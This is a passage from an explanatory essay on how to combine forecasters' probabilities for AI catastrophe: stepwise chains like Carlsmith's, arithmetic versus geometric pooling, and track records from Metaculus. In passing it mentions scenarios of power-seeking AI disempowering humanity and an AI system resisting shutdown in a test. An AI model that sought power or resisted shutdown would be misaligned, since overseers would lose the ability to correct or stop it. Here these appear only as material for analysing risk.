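| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
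| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median answer for the whole chain | | 0.3% | 1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that skip a step, such as a lab building dangerous systems out of curiosity when the incentives are weak. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. Modest changes at every step compound, so his low-end values for all six steps give about 1% and his high-end values about 40%.

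Good Judgment, a forecasting company, organized the superforecasters' review. In the first round, 21 people answered alone. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform with additional superforecasters, and everyone could update their answers in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith notes that the May medians multiply to about 0.2%, although the median answer for the whole chain was 1%. The last step, which he regards as largely a question of ethics, accounts for part of the difference between that product and his own 5%. Without it, the May medians multiply to 0.5%.

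Multiplying medians can give a figure that is too low or too high, because a different person may be in the middle at each step. In the first round, the figure was three times too high. Suppose three people answer a two-step chain with 90% and 50%, 50% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. Both step medians are 50%, which multiply to 25%, while the median of the three products is 45%. If the answers are instead 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%, the step medians still multiply to 25%, but the median product is 9%.

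### Two people and two steps

The arithmetic and geometric pools behave more predictably. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of the two steps in a chain and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying first gives 81% and 1%, which pool to 41% under the arithmetic rule and about 17% under the geometric rule. If the analyst pools each step first, both rules give 50% for each step and 25% for the chain.

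For the arithmetic pool, the gap between the two orders is the covariance between the steps. Let person $i$ give the steps probabilities $a_i$ and $b_i$, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i b_i-\bar a\,\bar b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)$$

The right-hand side is positive when people who are above average on one step tend to be above average on the other. In the example, one person is 0.4 above the average on both steps and the other is 0.4 below on both. Each person's deviations multiply to 0.16, so their average is also 0.16, which is the gap between 41% and 25%. If people disagree about only one step, the covariance is zero and the order makes no difference. With a third step, the same formula applies if the product of the first two is treated as a single step, so the gap can keep growing.

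Pooling each step with equal weights also ignores what the first step's occurrence would indicate about whose estimates to trust. If the first step happens, the person who gave it 90% should get nine times the weight of the person who gave it 10%. The pooled probability of the second step is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%. Multiplying this by the 50% for the first step gives 41%, the same as multiplying before pooling. Multiplying first is therefore the consistent order for anyone who accepts the arithmetic pool for the whole chain.

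The geometric pool follows a different pattern. Multiplying first always gives a lower result, unless everyone agrees on every step. To see why, write $x$ and $y$ for a person's log-odds against the two steps, in natural logarithms. The odds against both happening are

$$\frac{1}{ab}-1=(1+e^{x})(1+e^{y})-1=e^{x}+e^{y}+e^{x+y}$$

The logarithm of this sum is a convex function of $x$ and $y$, so by Jensen's inequality its average over people is at least its value at the average $x$ and $y$. Multiplying first gives the average, and pooling first gives the value at the averages. Both are log-odds against the catastrophe, so multiplying first gives a probability no higher than pooling first does. The same argument works for any number of steps.

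Longer chains widen the gaps. In the next table, one person still gives every step 90% and the other gives every step 10%.

| Steps | Multiply first, arithmetic pool | Multiply first, geometric pool | Pool each step first, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 17% | 25% |
| 4 | 32.8% | 1.4% | 6.25% |
| 6 | 26.6% | 0.11% | 1.6% |

For six steps, the two rules give the same result if you pool first, because averaging each step to 50% removes the disagreement between the estimates. If you multiply first, the results differ by a factor of 250.

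### Why one person's answers go together

A person's answers to successive steps often depend on the same background beliefs. Someone who expects developers to catch problems early will probably give low probabilities for steps 3, 4 and 5 of Carlsmith's chain, while someone who distrusts developers and governments will give high ones. This link can be weaker when each answer is conditional on the earlier steps. To answer step 4, a person who thinks safe AI is easy to build has to imagine that it has turned out to be hard, and they might then be as worried as anyone.

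In the first round, 20 of the 21 superforecasters gave a number for every step. Averaging their products gives 1.5%, and multiplying their step averages gives 0.9%. One forecaster, who answered 85% or more on five of the six steps, accounts for over half of the 1.5%. Without that person, both methods give about 0.7%, so this group offers little evidence that forecasters generally tend to be optimistic or pessimistic at every step.

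### The synthetic forecasts in "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 Froolow, a health economist, surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong and two related sites. The resulting essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, answers a prize question about the chance of catastrophe once someone has built artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, or AGI). Froolow therefore left out Carlsmith's first step and the 2070 deadline. Because the question concerned only out-of-control AI, Froolow also added a step for the chance that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task.

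Froolow replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, then took the geometric pool of the answers for each step. The six results were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%. Their product is 18.7%, which Froolow calls the "naïve" estimate.

For the main estimate, Froolow borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study the number of alien civilizations. A computer draws the answer to each of the six steps from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplies the answers into one synthetic forecast. Froolow made 5,000 of these forecasts. Their geometric pool was 1.6%, which is the essay's headline figure, and their mean was about 9.7%.

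Drawing each step independently removes any correlation between a respondent's answers and creates combinations that nobody holds. With 42 respondents and six steps, there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations of respondents' answers, and only 42 of them take every answer from the same person. The 5,000 synthetic forecasts almost certainly include none of those 42. In the example with two people and two steps, independent drawing produces forecasts of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1% equally often, although neither person believes 9%. This lowers the mean from 41% to 25% and the geometric pool from 17% to 12.5%.

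Froolow later computed the product of each respondent's own answers, so all three approaches are available for the survey:

| What the analyst pools | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own product | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| 5,000 synthetic forecasts | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each step, followed by multiplication | 9.7% | 18.7% |

Independent drawing lowers the mean by 44% and the geometric pool by 30%, compared with multiplying each respondent's own answers. Most of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% occurs without random drawing, because multiplying each respondent's answers before pooling already lowers the geometric figure to 2.3%.

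The essay's explanation is that people neglect uncertainty about the steps. One low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer can't offset it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. This describes a typical synthetic forecast well, but it doesn't apply to the mean. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, which is why 9.7% appears twice in the table. Uncertainty about the steps lowers the headline estimate only because that estimate is a geometric pool.

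When the analyst pools each step first, the geometric result is almost twice the arithmetic one. This reversal, seen earlier with likely events, occurs here because respondents thought most of the steps were likely.

A few extreme answers also had a large effect. When Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric pool of the synthetic forecasts rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

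### Which total to pool

Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher who generally favors geometric pooling, objected to the assumption that answers to different steps are independent. He argued that Froolow should have pooled each respondent's total probability geometrically. This would remove the invented combinations, but the survey provides two ways to get each respondent's total. Multiplying each respondent's own step probabilities and pooling the products gives 2.3%. Pooling the same respondents' direct estimates of the overall probability in the same way gives 23.2%, ten times as high.

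Froolow takes the closeness of the 23.2% and the 18.7% as a sign that people's answers were consistent. But the 18.7% comes from pooling before multiplying. The comparable figure is 2.3%, which suggests that at least some respondents' steps imply far lower totals than the ones they stated. Part of the gap could arise even if people answered consistently. A catastrophe could happen without following the chain, so the direct answer should be somewhat higher. Also, the replacement of zeros raises a direct answer of 0% to 1%, while six small step answers can multiply to much less than that. Still, Froolow acknowledged that almost every participant had put the overall risk above the headline figure of 1.6%.

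Some readers objected to using the 1.6% figure for bets, but Froolow's main defense is that people should look at the whole distribution instead of any average. More than half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. If the risk is probably very low but possibly very high, a funder might want to find out which it is before choosing a strategy, and a single middling number would hide that uncertainty.

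This is reasonable advice, but drawing the estimates independently changes the distribution as well as the averages. In the two-person example, half of the synthetic forecasts are 9%, although the two people's real totals are 1% and 81%. It would be better to publish the distribution of the respondents' own products. Even those products describe the spread of opinion. Reading them as the chances of living in a safe or dangerous world also assumes that each opinion is equally likely to be right.

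Pooling each step before multiplying makes more sense when different people know about different steps. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected estimates of individual factors from a literature in which few authors covered every factor. For AI, an engineer might be the best source on whether safe systems are hard to build, and an expert on government the best source on whether the authorities could contain a failure. Combining their answers loses nothing if neither has an informed view of the other's subject. But the second expert must still give an estimate that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

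### The multiple-stage fallacy

Both methods start from people's probability estimates for separate steps, which may already be biased. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI safety writer Yudkowsky criticizes splitting an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities until the result looks negligible. He argues that people fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier stages had happened, and forget that an event can occur without passing through every stage. He adds that people prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages can push the result as low as anyone likes.

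Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. At 50% for each of the remaining two, his chance should have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

The covariance from the two-person example can also explain how a single forecaster makes this error. Suppose a forecaster thinks Trump has a 10% chance of passing each stage if the usual rules of politics apply and a 90% chance if they don't, and considers the two cases equally likely. Each stage on its own then has a probability of 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The correct probability of passing all six is 26.6%, as in the table of longer chains. After four successes, the forecaster would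 be almost certain that the usual rules don't apply, and the chance of passing the last two would be 81%, close to the markets' estimate.

Defenders of the method reply that if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages, the product is the probability of the whole chain, however many stages it has. According to a comment under Yudkowsky's post, the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, used the method all the time. Carlsmith points out that a direct guess has its own bias, because it can hide how many separate things must go wrong. He restated his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak test, because he was used to thinking in six steps and deliberately kept the answers consistent.

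Froolow ran a somewhat better test by merging the steps into four. The geometric pool barely changed, though forecasts of around one in a million disappeared. So the number of steps alone doesn't explain the low headline estimate. However, merging existing answers can't show how people would have answered a four-step survey.

Direct answers tend to be higher than products. Because of the worry about multiple stages, Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their direct answers differed from the products of their steps. In the first round, 18 of them gave a number for the whole chain as well as for every step. Their direct answers average 2.6% and their products 1.6%. Two people more than account for the difference. One gave 15% directly, but their steps multiply to 0.4%, and the other gave 5%, but their steps multiply to 0.007%. They may have forgotten to condition the later steps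 on the earlier ones, or they may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind.

No pooling rule can correct this bias when everyone shares it. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, the whole chain's probability is 74%. If everyone lowers each answer to 80% to avoid seeming overconfident, every product is 26%, and pooling those products still gives 26%.

### When several protections have to fail

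Carlsmith's chain lists what has to go wrong, while *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four protective layers that could save humanity. Technical limits might keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying humanity. Or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy humanity. Kate Vredenburgh's commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), notes that this reverses the usual approach of starting from humanity's survival and asking how likely a catastrophe is.

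The arithmetic is the same, though. Write $T$, $C$, $A$ and $O$ for the success of technical limits, a ban (the "cultural plateau"), alignment and oversight. Doom requires all four to fail:

$$P(D)=P(\neg T)\,P(\neg C\mid\neg T)\,P(\neg A\mid\neg T,\neg C)\,P(\neg O\mid\neg T,\neg C,\neg A)$$

Because this is again a product of conditional probabilities, the order effect appears in full and in the same direction. Suppose one person gives each of four layers a 90% chance of failing and another gives each 10%. As in the earlier table's four-step case, multiplying first gives an arithmetic pool of 32.8% and a geometric pool of 1.4%, while pooling each layer first gives 6.25% under both rules.

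That 6.25% is also the figure for a single person who has no idea about any layer and gives each one 50%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even this person should give a higher answer, because the layers depend on one another. People might well use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half of the chance of successful oversight comes from such methods, that chance drops from 50% to 25% once alignment has failed, and the probability of doom rises to 9.4%. This is a 50% increase, though Grossi gives it as roughly 33%. If another equal share of oversight depends on a successful ban, the probability rises to 10.4%.

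*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises a similar concern about safety techniques, all of which rely on fallible people and on devices that can malfunction. If two layers rely on the same people or devices, one mistake could disable both.

Grossi's correction accounts for how the layers affect each other in the world, and each person has to build it into their own conditional estimates. The covariance correction accounts for whether the same people are pessimistic about every layer. Pooling the layers before multiplying discards that information, even if everyone has conditioned perfectly.

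The order effect changes direction when any one of several routes is enough for catastrophe. Suppose two people consider two such routes and agree that they are independent. One person gives each route a 90% chance, and the other gives each 10%. Their total probabilities of catastrophe are 99% and 19%, which pool to 59% arithmetically and 83% geometrically. Pooling the estimates for each route first gives a total of 75% under both rules. Combining each person's answers first therefore lowers the arithmetic pool and raises the geometric one, because survival now requires several things to happen together.

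Omitting possible paths also biases the two approaches in opposite directions. Carlsmith's product is a lower bound because catastrophe could happen in ways his steps don't cover. The layered model gives an upper bound because humanity could survive in ways it doesn't list, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne concede in their replies to critics. They are willing to add a fifth story, in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones, but doubt that missing stories inflate the estimate much.

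Grossi is less confident that anyone can correct for the missing stories. Adding a catch-all layer with a 50% chance of success halves the 6.25% to about 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four stories, each with a 50% chance, the figure falls to 0.39%. That eightfold difference depends only on how many stories the catch-all is divided into, and it would affect every respondent who used the same list.

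## Formal arguments and track records

Dividing a catch-all category into more scenarios can change one person's estimate of the risk. A finer list of outcomes can also change the geometric pool of several people's estimates, even when nobody's probability of catastrophe changes. The arithmetic pool doesn't have this problem, but its result can depend on whether people pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Much of the formal debate about pooling is over which of these two flaws is worse.

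### Pooling before or after new evidence

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if a group that learns a new fact gets the same result whether it updates before or after pooling. Members can each update their own estimate and then pool, or pool first and update the pooled estimate. The statistician Albert Madansky introduced the idea in a 1964 memo for the RAND Corporation, *Externally Bayesian Groups*. He wanted the group's decisions to look, to an outsider, like those of a single person who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.

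In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) motivate external Bayesianity with the example of a company whose product has injured people. Suppose the board is liable if the probability it collectively assigned to injury was above some threshold. If the pooling rule isn't externally Bayesian, the board's liability might depend on whether a court pools the members' opinions before or after updating them, even though each member's beliefs are the same in both cases.

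The geometric pool has the property, and the proof takes one line. Let $L$ be the likelihood ratio of the evidence, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by $L$. If all $n$ people accept the same $L$, then

$$\left(Lo_1 \times Lo_2 \times \dots \times Lo_n\right)^{1/n} = L\left(o_1 \times o_2 \times \dots \times o_n\right)^{1/n}$$

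The left side updates first and the right side pools first.

As a numerical check, suppose the forecasters at 10% and 0.1% both learn something with a likelihood ratio of 10. Their estimates rise to 52.6% and 0.99%.

| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Arithmetic pool | 26.8% | 34.7% |

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions the geometric pool is the only externally Bayesian rule. The pool's weights can be unequal but must add up to one. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) later described every externally Bayesian rule, including some that are not geometric pools. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) gives the condition that singles out the geometric pool: apart from a final rescaling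 to 100%, the pooled probability of an outcome may depend only on the probabilities people gave to that outcome.

Defenders of the arithmetic pool can reasonably reply that the weights should shift toward whichever forecaster thought the evidence more likely, just as they should when the first step of a chain happens. The first forecaster thought the evidence 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 = 1.9 times as likely as it would be in a world without a catastrophe, and the second thought it 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 = 1.009 times as likely. If they started with equal weights, their weights should now be 65% and 35%. The weighted average of their updated estimates is then 0.65 × 52.6% + 0.35 × 0.99%, or 34.7% before rounding the weights, which is exactly the figure from pooling first.

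The arithmetic pool is consistent if the weights change with the evidence, but people often make the mistake of going back to equal weights after each update. An organization that surveys the same experts every year and takes a plain average is resetting the weights each time, so its series of averages won't behave like the opinion of one consistent person.

The geometric pool's advantage also depends on everyone accepting the same likelihood ratio, which is doubtful for AI. Suppose an AI system resists shutdown in a test. One forecaster might consider this ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming, while another might consider it equally likely either way, a ratio of 1. After they update, the geometric pool's odds rise by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2. But they can't pool first and then update, because they have no agreed ratio to apply. The participants in the Existential Risk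 Persuasion Tournament read each other's arguments for months without converging, as one would expect if they disagreed about what the evidence implied. Pettigrew and Weisberg also point out in *Geometric Pooling* that the property covers only evidence that everyone learns, and that combining evidence people hold separately is a different problem.

Elkin and Pettigrew's general definition allows for different readings of the evidence. To satisfy it, the group has to pool its members' probabilities for each of the four combinations of outcome (catastrophe or no catastrophe) and evidence (failed test or no failed test). The geometric pool of these four probabilities can imply a different risk of catastrophe than the geometric pool of the original two estimates.

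### Splitting "no catastrophe" in two

A pooling rule satisfies marginalization if the pooled probability of an event stays the same no matter how the group divides up the alternatives. Elkin and Pettigrew treat this as equivalent to requiring that the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. They suggest it would be odd if a group's probability that a coin lands heads depended on what its members thought about global temperatures.

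The arithmetic pool always satisfies marginalization, because adding up averages gives the average of the sums. To test the geometric pool, keep the forecasters' estimates of catastrophe at 10% and 0.1%, and divide "no catastrophe" into a safe economic transformation and a stall in AI progress:

| Outcome | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
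| Catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.7% |
| AI safely transforms the economy | 80% | 9.9% | 44.95% | 47.6% |
| AI progress stalls | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50.7% |

With only two outcomes, the geometric pool for catastrophe was 1.04%. It is now 1.7%, although neither forecaster has changed their mind about catastrophe.

With more than two outcomes, the geometric pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The mean for catastrophe is 1% in both cases. The mean for "no catastrophe" as a single outcome is 94.8%, but the means for its two parts add up to only 58.1%, because the forecasters disagree about which part is likely. Rescaling therefore raises the catastrophe figure more than before. This always happens in the same direction, because for any probabilities $a_1, a_2$ from one person and $b_1, b_2$ from another,

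$$\sqrt{a_1b_1}+\sqrt{a_2b_2}\le\sqrt{(a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2)}$$

The two sides are equal only if both people divide the total in the same proportions. Otherwise, splitting the good outcomes raises the geometric pool for catastrophe, and splitting the catastrophe lowers it. Suppose the first forecaster's 10% consists of 9% for an AI takeover and 1% for human misuse of AI, and the second's 0.1% consists of 0.01% for takeover and 0.09% for misuse. If "no catastrophe" is again a single outcome, the two kinds of catastrophe pool to a total of 0.63%.

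The effect can be much larger. If the first forecaster gives 89.99% to the safe transformation and 0.01% to a stall, and the second gives 0.01% and 99.89%, the geometric pool for catastrophe is 34%, more than three times the higher of the two estimates. Each forecaster has almost ruled out the good outcome the other thinks most likely, so catastrophe is the only outcome that neither considers nearly impossible.

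Some statisticians consider this kind of result a merit. Dennis Lindley argued in 1983 that marginalization is a flawed requirement. If you treat other people's probabilities as data, the full list can contain information that you lose by merging outcomes. Neyman and Roughgarden, in their work on learning expert weights, support this view with an example. One expert gives three outcomes 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and another gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The geometric pool gives the third outcome 94.6%, although both experts gave it just under 50%. If both are calibrated, each has found strong evidence against a different outcome, which leaves only the third.

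This reasoning is sound when the experts have each eliminated something, as two detectives might each clear a different suspect. It is much less convincing in the AI example. One forecaster may be confident that progress will continue and the other that it will stall, only because they start from different assumptions about technology. They can't both be right, and at least one is badly overconfident. Their disagreement about economic growth would be a strange reason to put the chance of extinction at 34%.

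Anyone who uses the geometric pool for AI risk therefore has to choose a list of outcomes and defend it. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, pooling all five long-run outcomes geometrically would give "extremely bad" a probability at least as high as merging the other four into one outcome before pooling. Using only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, is a sensible convention that makes results comparable, but the formula doesn't require it.

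The order effect in chains of steps is partly the same phenomenon. Suppose again that one person gives each of two independent steps 90% and another gives each 10%. The first person's probabilities for the four combinations (both steps, only the first, only the second, neither) are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, and the second person's are the reverse. Every combination has a geometric mean of 9%, so each pools to 25% once the four are rescaled to total 100%. Pooling each step first and then multiplying also gives 25% for both steps. If the only outcomes are "both steps happen" and "anything else", the geometric pool for both steps is 17%, the same as multiplying each person's probabilities first and then pooling.

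Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) note in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that when there are three or more outcomes, arithmetic pooling is the only method that both satisfies marginalization and preserves unanimous opinions. With fixed weights, it is externally Bayesian only if one person has all the weight. A group that wants to give several people a say therefore has to give up at least one of these three properties.

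### Every score has a matching pool

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. The two best-known proper rules are the logarithmic score described earlier and the quadratic or Brier score, which penalizes the squared error. If $p$ is the forecast, the penalties are:

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
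|---|---|---|
| Brier score | $(1-p)^2$ | $p^2$ |
| Logarithmic score | $-\ln p$ | $-\ln(1-p)$ |

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) show that each proper scoring rule has a matching pooling rule. A forecast gets one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't. The pooled forecast is the one for which the first score minus the second equals the average of that difference across the forecasters.

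Take the difference between a forecast's score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't, with higher scores being better. Under the Brier score, this difference is $p^2-(1-p)^2 = 2p-1$, so averaging the differences is the same as averaging the probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, it is $\ln p-\ln(1-p)$, which is the log-odds. The Brier score therefore matches the arithmetic pool, and the logarithmic score matches the geometric pool. There are infinitely many other proper scores, each with its own pool.

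The matching pool maximizes the worst-case improvement in score over picking one of the experts at random. Suppose a client pays you according to the score of your forecast. You know nothing about the subject, so you hire two experts and pay each half of what their own forecast would have earned. Your profit is your score minus the average of theirs. The matching pool gives you the largest profit you can guarantee, and that profit is the same whatever the outcome.

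For experts at 10% and 0.1%, the improvements are:

| Score | Pool | If the catastrophe happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Arithmetic (5.05%) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Brier | Geometric (1.04%) | −0.075 | 0.0049 |
| Logarithmic | Arithmetic (5.05%) | 1.62 | 0.0014 |
| Logarithmic | Geometric (1.04%) | 0.043 | 0.043 |

The arithmetic pool has the largest guaranteed improvement over a randomly chosen expert under the Brier score, and the geometric pool has the largest under the logarithmic score. Under the Brier score, the geometric pool can do worse than a random expert. Under the logarithmic score, the arithmetic pool always does at least slightly better than a random expert here, but its guaranteed improvement is only about a thirtieth of the geometric pool's.

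The guarantee is not evidence of accuracy. Under the logarithmic score, the arithmetic pool does much better if the catastrophe happens and slightly worse if it doesn't, so it has the better expected score whenever the true probability is above about 2.6%. Knowing which pool will score better on average therefore requires knowing roughly how likely the catastrophe is, which is what pooling was meant to estimate.

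Neyman and Roughgarden also describe the matching pool as a compromise. The experts' average loss from giving their own answers would be smaller if the pooled figure were the true probability than if any other figure were. Again, this measures only how far the pool is from the experts' answers, so it doesn't show how accurate those answers are.

The theorem therefore makes the choice of pool depend on the choice of score. Neyman and Roughgarden treat the choice of score as a value judgment about which errors matter. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and someone says 1%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for this error is the same as for saying 50.9% when the truth is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the first error is about 40 times that for the second. Someone who thinks it important to distinguish a 0.1% risk of extinction from a 1% risk therefore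 has a reason to use the logarithmic score, and with it the geometric pool. But they need to hold that view already, because the mathematics doesn't support it.

### How the pools have performed

The strongest practical argument for the geometric pool is its greater accuracy on real questions. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared pooling rules on forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric pool had better Brier scores than the arithmetic pool or the median. A version that raised the pooled odds to a power, pushing the result toward 0 or 1, did better still. This suggests that the forecasters were collectively too cautious, and that the geometric pool did better partly because its estimates were less cautious.

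A forecaster who writes as Simon M made a larger comparison, using 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The median question had 78 forecasters. Lower scores are better:

| Rule | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier, equal weights | Logarithmic, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.122 | 0.138 | 0.392 |

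The geometric pool comes first in every column, even under the Brier score, the score that matches the arithmetic pool. The worst-case guarantee evidently didn't determine which rule did better on average.

However, the geometric pool's lead was only 0.006, and both pools had far better Brier scores than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the arithmetic pool's score by 0.016 and the geometric pool's by 0.014, more than twice the gap between them. An arithmetic pool of mostly recent forecasts (0.122) was more accurate than a geometric pool that weighted old and new forecasts equally (0.130).

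Some of the lead may come from Metaculus users' tendency to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve "yes", which favored a rule that gives lower figures for unlikely events. The uncorrected geometric mean of the probabilities scored 0.114, even better than the geometric pool. It never gives a higher figure than the geometric pool, so it benefited more from the bias. In a later rerun, it no longer scored better.

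Underconfidence probably isn't the whole explanation. Metaculus forecasts had become much better calibrated by 2020, and the geometric pool still scored better than the arithmetic pool on a more recent set of 330 questions (0.090 versus 0.094).

In 1978 David Seaver asked 11 groups of four people 100 general-knowledge questions and found that arithmetic and geometric pools performed about equally well. The individual answers lay between 5% and 95%, which limits how far the pools can diverge. Even a group with three answers of 5% and one of 95% has an arithmetic pool of 27.5% and a geometric pool of 18.7%.

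### From Metaculus to extinction

These comparisons give a modest reason to prefer the geometric pool for ordinary forecasting questions. They give much less reason to prefer it for AI catastrophe, because they include almost none of the disagreement that makes the choice of pool important.

Simon M's code places forecasts on a grid from 1% to 99%, so it can't represent 0.1% or one in a million. For the earlier group of five people at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 90%, the grid would turn the first two answers into 1%. The arithmetic pool would hardly change, at 20.6%, but the geometric pool would rise from 1.6% to 6.0%, and the ratio between them would fall from 13 to about 3.5. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, half of the nonzero answers on AI extinction by 2100 were at or below 1%, and a test on this grid can't show whether a pooling rule handles answers below 1% well.

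Most of the Metaculus questions also seem to have had probabilities much closer to 50% than a question about extinction would. A calibrated forecast of $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, so a score of 0.12 corresponds to questions with a probability of about 14% or 86%. Errors among very small probabilities also barely affect the Brier score. If a type of event happens 0.1% of the time, a rule that always gives 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but its average score is only 0.00008 worse than that of a rule that always gives 0.1%. That difference is about one seventy-fifth of the gap between the two pools on Metaculus.

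The forecasters could also learn from their mistakes and correct habits such as overconfidence, because their questions usually resolved within a few years at most. How well the geometric pool works depends on how people's errors are distributed, and that distribution could easily be different for extinction, where nobody has had such feedback.

### How many questions would settle it

One could instead collect questions on which people disagree as widely as they do about AI, then see which pool comes closer to the observed frequency. Suppose the arithmetic pool is about 20% and the geometric pool about 1.6% on every question, as for the group of five, and that one of these figures is the true frequency. With 22 unrelated questions, choosing 20% if at least two of the events happened and 1.6% otherwise would have just under a 5% chance of error, whichever figure is true.

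The numbers grow quickly for rarer events, as the next table shows. It uses the same 5% limit on both kinds of error. The middle row is close to the tournament's two pools for AI extinction.

| Pools to tell apart | Questions needed | Events needed to favor the higher figure | Confidence in the lower figure after one event fails to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% and 20% | 22 | 2 | 55% |
| 0.45% and 5% | 124 | 3 | 51% |
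| 0.1% and 1% | 628 | 3 | 50.2% |

These are minimums. If the true frequency could also lie between the two pools, it would take more questions to locate it.

The last column shows why a single event can't settle which pool is more accurate. Suppose one pool gives an AI catastrophe a 1.6% chance, the other gives it 20%, and we start with equal confidence in both. If no catastrophe happens, that outcome had a 98.4% chance under the first figure and 80% under the second. The ratio of 1.23 raises confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 55%. For pools of 0.1% and 1%, the absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favoring the higher figure by a factor of 10 to 12.5, but if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to use that evidence.

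Twenty-two questions is a manageable number. A comparison restricted to resolved questions with very wide disagreement would be more informative than existing comparisons, but it would still test the pooling methods on elections, epidemics or wars. Applying the results to AI catastrophe would require an argument that people's errors about it follow the same pattern.

Asking many questions about AI itself would bring the test closer to the subject, but the answers would no longer be unrelated. If progress is much faster than expected, many unlikely events could happen together. When every pair of $n$ outcomes has a correlation of $\rho$, the observed frequency is only as precise as one from

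$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

unrelated questions. With a correlation of 0.2, 22 questions are worth about four unrelated ones and 628 are worth about five. Adding more questions never gets the total above five, well short of the 22 needed even to tell 1.6% from 20%.

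## Rival worldviews or separate evidence

Since track records can't show which pool suits AI catastrophe, it may help to ask why the estimates differ. Suppose again that one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.1%. They might be using rival models of how AI will develop, only one of which can be right. Or they might have started with the same opinion and then learned different things. These explanations lead to different formulas, neither of which is the geometric pool.

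### When exactly one model is right

Let $M_i$ mean that forecaster $i$'s model is right, let $w_i$ be the probability of that, and suppose the forecaster's answer $p_i$ is the probability of catastrophe $D$ according to the model. If exactly one of the models is right, the law of total probability gives

$$P(D)=\sum_i P(M_i)\,P(D\mid M_i)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

With equal weights, this gives the arithmetic pool, which is 5.05% for the pair. The philosopher Toby Ord has said he often thinks about conflicting forecasts in this way. The pool barely changes when the lower answer falls from 0.1% to one in a trillion, because there is still a 50% chance that the other model is right and the risk is 10%.

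The formula fails if both models could be wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they are, and that the risk in that case is 30%. The total rises from 5.05% to 0.8 × 5.05% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 10%. The formula also fails if both models could be right. One forecaster may have considered only loss of control over AI, and the other only deliberate misuse. If those dangers are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or 10.1%, about twice the average.

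### When forecasters share a prior

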